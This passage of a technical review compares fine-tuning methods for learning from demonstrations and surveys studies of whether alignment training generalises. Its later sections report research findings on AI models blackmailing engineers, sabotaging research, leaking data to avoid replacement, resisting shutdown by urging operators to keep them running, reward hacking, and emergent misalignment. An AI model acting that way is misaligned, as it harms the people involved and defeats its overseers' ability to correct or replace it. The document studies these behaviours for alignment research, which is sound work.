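The margin m measures how far the new model has shifted towards the demonstration and away from the old response, and λ is a constant. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response.

Chen, Deng and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on 200,000 conversations, and reused the prompts and answers from 50,000 of them. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average on six general benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 63.2%, while two more epochs of SFT added less than one point. OpenAI's models, not people, wrote the conversations that the researchers call human-annotated, so the gains came from a large supply of answers by stronger models.

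SPIN did much worse with few demonstrations. In Shaikh and colleagues' tests with seven texts per writer, it won 51.6% of comparisons on emails and blog posts and 62.1% on news articles, less than SFT in both cases. They suspect that SPIN overfits because it measures the margin against a new reference model each round, whereas DITTO keeps the original one. When they updated DITTO's reference model each round, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 45.8%.

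Swamy and colleagues proved that SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT when it is simplified to use −m as the loss and to sample each response y′ from the current model. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.2, "green" 0.5 and "grey" 0.3, and the demonstration says "blue". Each pair of demonstration and sampled answer raises the logit of "blue" by one unit and lowers the logit of the sampled answer by one unit. Averaged over the samples, the changes are +0.8 for "blue", −0.5 for "green" and −0.3 for "grey", the same as under SFT.

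The result holds because lowering the probability of samples from the current model has no effect on average. It is equivalent to RL in which every response gets the same reward. SFT already lowers the probability of responses the model is likely to write, so adding negative examples does not by itself explain why SPIN should beat SFT.

Unlike the simplified version, the version of SPIN that people use has a logistic loss, which gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the margin m grows, from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.12 at m = 2. If λ is 0.1, the weight reaches 0.12 once the demonstration has gained 10 nats of log-probability and the old response has lost 10. Memorising a 200-token demonstration with an average loss of 0.7 nats per token would require a gain of 140 nats. SPIN's updates may therefore shrink well before SFT's would.

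The samples also come from the previous round's model rather than the current one. Once the current model differs from the previous one, the samples' effects no longer cancel, and they push the two models further apart. With −m as the loss, this push would never stop, because the model could always lower the loss by making the old responses less likely. Chen, Deng and colleagues chose the logistic loss partly for this reason.

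At the start of each round, the new and old models are identical, so every margin is zero and SPIN's expected update is a scaled copy of SFT's. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the process converges only when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations, which is also where the SFT loss is lowest. Any advantage over SFT must therefore come from how the model changes during training or from stopping before it matches that distribution.

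### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, then trains a policy to maximise it. This could work better than copying the demonstrations, partly because checking an output can be easier than generating one (the generation–verification gap).

Sun describes an adversarial form of the method. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a response came from the demonstrator instead of the model. The policy then maximises

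reward = log D − log(1 − D)

If the demonstrator writes a response with probability 0.3 and the model with probability 0.1, a perfect discriminator gives D = 0.75 and a reward of 1.10. Swapping the two probabilities gives a reward of −1.10. Maximising the average reward with a perfect discriminator minimises the reverse KL from the model to the demonstrator, so the method should be mode-seeking, whereas SFT is mass-covering. But with only a few demonstrations, the discriminator could overfit by memorising them, as the model can in SFT.

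Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward r whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The best policy maximises the reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. They show that this is equivalent to choosing r to maximise, and π to minimise,

average of [r(demonstration) − r(model's response)] / β + KL(π ‖ π_ref)

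The reward step widens the score gap between the demonstrations and the model's responses. The policy step narrows this gap by training the model to produce higher-scoring responses while keeping it near the reference model.

In their example, the reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2β, inverse RL gives it a probability of 0.79 and each of the others about 0.11. The limit on the reward causes this difference, because raising it brings the inverse RL solution ever closer to SFT's.

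They tested one version with a separate reward model and one without. The gradient they derive for the second version is the one in Swamy and colleagues' theorem, so in expectation it is the same as SFT's. In practice they add a logistic function, which makes the method a form of SPIN with more frequent sampling. On the model that Chen, Deng and colleagues used, it raised the benchmark average from 59.5% to 61.0%, which SPIN also reached with equally long training. Renewing the samples more often did not steadily raise the average, which was 61.0% with 10 renewals and 60.3% with 16.

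The version with a separate reward model used 10,000 responses that people had preferred in comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. It scored higher than SFT on new prompts, but the reward model that judged the results had also selected the training responses. In a more informative test, the researchers trained models only on preferred responses, then gave them new prompts. SFT assigned more probability to rejected responses than to preferred ones, while both inverse-RL versions favoured the preferred ones. This suggests that comparing demonstrations with the model's own outputs can teach it something about which responses people reject, even though it never sees any of them.

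Swamy and colleagues also cite *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) as cases where interactive training beat plain SFT.

### Self-distillation from a demonstration in the prompt

On-policy self-distillation relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, and drops the assumption that the demonstration is better than every attempt the model makes. The student gets only the question and writes a response. The teacher is the same model with the demonstration added to its prompt, along with an instruction to reason in its own way. Training then works as in distillation from a stronger model, except that the teacher's advantage comes from having the demonstration in its prompt.

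Robert and Qader (2026) review this work, mostly on mathematics, in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They trace it to two methods that appeared within days of each other. In OPSD, by Zhao and colleagues, a frozen teacher receives a worked solution. In SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues, a slowly updated teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program the student wrote.

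In Zhao and colleagues' tests, OPSD matched or beat GRPO on mathematics using one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Each OPSD update took about twice as long as a GRPO update, so OPSD saved time by needing fewer updates. On the 2025 AIME problems, where one question is worth more than three points, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 36.7% to 43.9% at its best checkpoint and ended at 41.1%.

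A teacher with the solution in its prompt no longer needs to work out the answer. Suppose the student has just finished a calculation and gives "wait" a probability of 0.2 as the next word, because it often checks its work at that point. The teacher gives "wait" a probability of only 0.02. Training then makes the student less likely to check its work, even though it won't have the solution later.

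Robert and Qader report several consequences:

- Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms, although it helped ordinary instruction-tuned models.
- Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.
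- Kim and colleagues found that the student expressed less uncertainty and did much worse out of domain.

Customer-service transcripts cause a similar failure when they omit what the agent read on a second screen. If the teacher's prompt contains the agent's reply, "Your parcel is at the Leeds depot", the teacher gives "Leeds" a high probability, and the student learns to name a depot it cannot know. Robert and Qader therefore conclude that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student could work out that information for itself once deployed.

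One remedy is to show the teacher less. Kara and Ersoy gave it a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This beat showing it the full solution by 5.3 points, but it requires a critic model. A rubric listing what a good answer should contain may suit human demonstrators better. In the study Robert and Qader describe, rubrics preserved variety but improved accuracy only modestly, and handwritten rubrics worked much better than model-written ones.

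The evidence is mixed on how much self-distillation causes models to forget. One self-distillation method caused less forgetting than SFT. SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO over a sequence of tasks in one study, but less in Hübotter and colleagues' own tests. Robert and Qader conjecture that self-distillation falls between SFT and RL, and note that most of the experiments used models from one family, with at most a few billion parameters.

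Self-distillation also depends on how well the model can use a demonstration in its prompt. In Shaikh and colleagues' tests, Mistral imitated the writers less well with all seven texts in its prompt than it did after SFT. A student that matched that teacher exactly would still have been worse than the SFT model. More recent models may use examples better, and a developer can check this before self-distillation by comparing the prompted model with the SFT model.

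### Practising single turns of a recorded episode

The methods so far treat a response as a single piece of text. An agent's demonstration may contain dozens of turns, and repeating whole episodes for RL is slow. NVIDIA's *PivotRL* (2026) instead starts the model in the middle of a recorded episode and has it practise only the next turn. It needs a verifier (a program or another language model) to decide whether the model's action is acceptable at that point.

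Training that rewarded only an exact copy of the demonstrated action scored 57.3% on a test of conversational tool use, compared with 58.4% for SFT on the same data. Exact matching gives no reward to many good actions that differ from the recorded one, such as a search query with different wording. On 71% of randomly chosen turns, the sampled actions all succeeded or all failed, so the model learned nothing from them. PivotRL therefore accepts any action that serves the same purpose as the demonstrated one, and it trains only on turns where the starting model sometimes succeeds but often fails.

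The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately for four kinds of agent work, with these results in per cent:

| Test | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tool use | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| Software repair | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Command-line tasks | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| Web research | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

On unrelated tests, including mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, scores fell by an average of 9.5 points after SFT and rose by 0.2 after PivotRL. Joshi and colleagues' results with lower learning rates suggest that gentler SFT might have avoided some of that loss. On software repair, *PivotRL* reports that its method reached accuracy competitive with full RL while using a quarter as many turns of interaction.

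The paper explains the retention with a theorem similar to Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma. In any one situation, the ideal update moves probability from unacceptable actions to acceptable ones without changing the relative probabilities within either group. But the theorem does not cover how changing the model's shared weights affects its behaviour in a different situation, such as answering a mathematics question.

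PivotRL reverses the roles in DAgger by taking the situations from the demonstrator's recordings and having the model supply the actions. The model therefore still gets no practice at recovering from mistakes that the demonstrator never made.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed besides demonstrations | Demonstrations in the main test | Tests beyond the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
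| DITTO | Nothing | 7 human texts per writer | Programming, for one writer: large loss |
| SPIN | Nothing | 50,000 model-written answers | Six general benchmarks: gain |
| Inverse RL without a separate reward model | Nothing | 50,000 model-written answers | Six general benchmarks: small gain |
| Inverse RL with a separate reward model | A reward model, trained on the demonstrations | 10,000 responses people preferred | None |
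| Self-distillation | A model that learns well from its prompt | Worked mathematics solutions | Losses in some studies |
| PivotRL | A verifier and an environment for short exercises | Recorded agent episodes | Mathematics, science and programming: almost no change |

Among these studies, only Shaikh and colleagues' used a handful of human demonstrations, and they compared methods on how well they matched the same writer's style on new prompts. The gains on broader tests came from thousands of model-written answers or from training with a verifier. SPIN did poorly with seven texts per writer, so a method that works with 50,000 demonstrations may not work with a few.

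## Whether trained refusals, honesty and values carry over

Alignment training is meant to control what a model does when someone asks for help with a crime, when it could hide a mistake, or when it learns that its operator plans to replace it. Developers can write demonstrations for only a few such situations. A program can't check most of the answers, so researchers usually have another model judge the behaviour. The most informative tests put the model in situations unlike its training data.

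### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o1 reasoning models to handle harmful requests. Earlier methods used written safety policies only to label training data, so the model had to work out the policies from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the policies themselves:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
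2. They put the relevant policy in the prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters the results.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts and run SFT on the remaining text, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it unaided.
4. They run RL, using the same reward model to score new answers.

People wrote the policies, but none of the reasoning or answers. As in self-distillation, the model learns to behave the same way without the extra text as it did with it.

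OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones, and reported that o1 generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations. In one example, o1 decoded a request written in a simple cipher, recognised that the user wanted help evading the police, and refused. But OpenAI's main results compare o1 with finished models that differ from it in much more than safety training, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of SFT and RL.

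Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had smaller models learn how to reason about safety from stronger ones. The smaller models picked up their teachers' reasoning patterns but could still keep unsafe behaviours from their own base models.

### SFT and RL on the same harmful requests

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two methods directly on refusals. They ran SFT on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 prompts with safe reasoning and answers, and RL on the same prompts with a published reward model. They also ran SFT on two other safety datasets. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 kinds of risk, and AttaQ uses a reward model to score answers to hostile questions. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are safer:

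| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

RL beat the best SFT run by 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT dataset made a much larger difference of up to 0.39, and training on SafeChain made Qwen less safe. The effect of a dataset also depended on the starting model. STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite by only 0.02. Granite started from a higher score, and Jia and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, so the answers suit models derived from it.

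The RL run also benefited from a reward model trained on other people's data. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, and none of the tests included harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The test requests were of the same general kind as the training requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about honesty or about conduct in agent tasks.

*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that uses SFT and then RL to train a model to spot malicious intent and withhold dangerous details. MoReBench, a more distant test that covers reasoning about moral choices, gave a weaker result, with only a modest improvement over competing methods.

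### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles. If this approach is right, demonstrations that include the reasons for good conduct should carry over better than demonstrations that leave them out. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*.

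The main tests were "honeypots", invented situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. The model works as an agent with tools and has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Such conduct also occurs in real situations. Anthropic (2026) cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of honeypot tests. Nearly all its alignment data had been ordinary chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think that in agent tasks it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems, including those in science fiction. They tried several SFT datasets:

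| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The model behaved well in every example in the second row, but training on about 10,000 of them had little effect. For the third row, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when generating answers, such as to be transparent and respect human decisions, and removed it before training. In these answers, the model made the same decisions but discussed the ethics more openly.

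The last dataset differs most from the test because in it the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. It still matched the effect of a honeypot dataset 28 times its size.

The plain examples were the model's own answers, chosen much as in rejection sampling. They were close to the model's usual output but were not effective, so in this case the content of the demonstrations mattered more than this similarity.

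It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on answers without this rewriting misbehaved in 19% of honeypot tests. But rewriting can improve an answer's judgement and tone as well as its explanation, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

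Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct. Training on plain honeypot examples had not reduced misalignment in such audits, while the model trained on advice got the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had also trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on situations like those in a test can therefore make the test unreliable without fixing misbehaviour elsewhere.

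### What a stated reason contributes

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the same idea on a behaviour that is easy to count. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics answers that ended in a box, then asked it for such things as gift advice:

| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
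|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers | 94.5% |
| The same, with the boxed answer left out of the loss | 97.4% |
| With a neutral sentence that does not mention boxes | 62.5% |

Stating the policy made it carry over almost completely, even without direct training on the boxes. The neutral sentence in the last row also raised the rate, although its only content was that the question belonged to a larger set. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain this effect. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, still about twice the rate for bare examples. An experiment that compares explained examples with bare ones may therefore overstate the effect of the explanation.

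They found a similar pattern with two more complex behaviours, concern for animals and self-preservation. The more explicit the arguments for the model's continued operation in the training answers, the more strongly the model defended it in new situations, so reasons can evidently help unwanted behaviour carry over too. In one test, the model acted as a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

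The trained behaviour was stronger when GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons than when the student rewrote the answers itself, but the student also lost more accuracy on GPQA's science questions.

### Explaining the examples in advance

The same demonstrations can fit several values equally well. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie. That preference could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or only for that type of cheese.

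They trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents that explained the preference, with a different explanation for each copy. Both copies then had identical SFT on the cheese examples. These demonstrations carried over differently because of the earlier documents. The first copy came to favour affordable art and transport, and the second came to favour pro-American political positions.

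The team then applied the method to agents that discover in a company's email that they may be replaced, and that could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. The documents explained why a model should accept its own impermanence. The SFT data contained only single-turn conversations, with no tools. These are the rates of harmful action:

| Model | Before | SFT with reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
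|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column imitates the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. On Qwen3-32B, this kind of SFT caught up when given enough examples (the team tried up to 80,000), and both methods came close to zero. The documents therefore helped most when there were few demonstrations, at least on this test.

Li and colleagues also took five rules and added either an explanation of each or the same length of more specific rules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

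Values in SFT data can also improve ordinary refusals. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from a safe role with stated principles generalised better than standard refusal training to unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests.

### Rewarding good conduct

The effects of RL can also carry over widely. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. A language model wrote conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and each came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of an RL run, and the rest was standard training. For comparison, another model had the same amount of RL without them.

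The first model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment, safety and health tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant in its favour on 30 tests and against it on three. In a stricter experiment, a model whose extra conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 tests, including some on deception and on cheating at programming tasks.

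The reward seems to have caused the improvement. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward.

Some of the gain came from the trained model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But even among prompts that neither model refused, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests that used data from real users, so the larger gains on artificial tests may overstate the change in ordinary use.

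The study did not include SFT. A natural comparison would have been rejection sampling on the same conversations, with the same criteria.

### Narrow training that spreads too far

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It had learned far too broad a lesson from its demonstrations, whereas models that generalise poorly usually learn one that is too narrow.

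In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect after SFT on bad advice in several subjects, including car maintenance. RL with a grader that rewarded bad advice also caused it. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

Data written by people had a weaker effect. It caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

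*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests why training on a narrow bad behaviour can make a model generally misaligned. General misalignment gives a lower loss than learning only the narrow behaviour, and it is more stable when researchers perturb the model. The researchers were able to train a model that learned only the narrow behaviour by adding a KL penalty.

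RL can cause emergent misalignment even when nobody means to reward bad behaviour. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating), then ran RL on tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point they began trying to sabotage safety research.

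*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking in a simple open-source environment. Closing the loopholes in the training tasks and inoculation prompting each reduced the misalignment. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave without the instruction.

Training on documents beforehand did not help, although the model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief. Documents did influence what the model learned from RL when they introduced a new association instead of overriding an old one. This may be why they worked so well in the cheese experiment, where the model was unlikely to already associate cream cheese with any particular value.

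A model can have undesirable traits even after its fine-tuning data has been screened. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that removing SFT examples with an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. The traits they studied included blackmail in a contrived test. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed in a stress test that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Developers therefore still need to test the trained model, even if they find nothing wrong with any single demonstration.

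### Whether the behaviour survives later training

Alignment training is rarely the last stage, and later training can weaken refusals even when its data doesn't mention them, as SFT on long mathematical reasoning did in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their alignment improvements would last through RL. They ran it on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already been trained on documents about Claude's constitution. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout the run. However, the RL tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result may not hold for long training on programming or mathematics.

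De la Fuente and Conmy got a less reassuring result with Li and colleagues' impermanence training. Later SFT on harmless data could erase the new behaviour while leaving the model's GPQA score intact. The behaviour survived better if the model had first trained on the explanatory documents, or if its alignment data included its own answers to ordinary prompts. Adding those answers only after alignment training restored lost GPQA accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

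Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to undo their training by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no RL at all. The smaller drop may therefore come from long RL in general rather than from rewarding good traits.

### The missing comparison on values

None of these studies compares SFT with on-policy RL by training copies of one model on the same situations, then reports how honest each copy is, or how well it keeps to its values, in other kinds of situations. Jia and colleagues come closest, but only for refusals. Kutasov and colleagues also ran RL on the prompts from their SFT experiments and mention "similar effects", but give no figures. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes training models on one value at a time, by SFT and by DPO, and measuring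 the effect on other values, but neither method is on-policy.

Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT rather than later stages such as RL. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they caution that this may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini. The finding also comes from one company's recipe, in which SFT and RL used different data for different purposes.

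The main experiments on reasons and traits also lack human demonstrations. Models wrote the training answers or the scoring criteria, usually guided by principles that people had written. A fairer comparison could have the same people spend equal time writing a few hundred answers with reasons for SFT and scoring criteria for RL. People who had no part in the training would need to judge the results, in case the model had only learned to score well with its grader.
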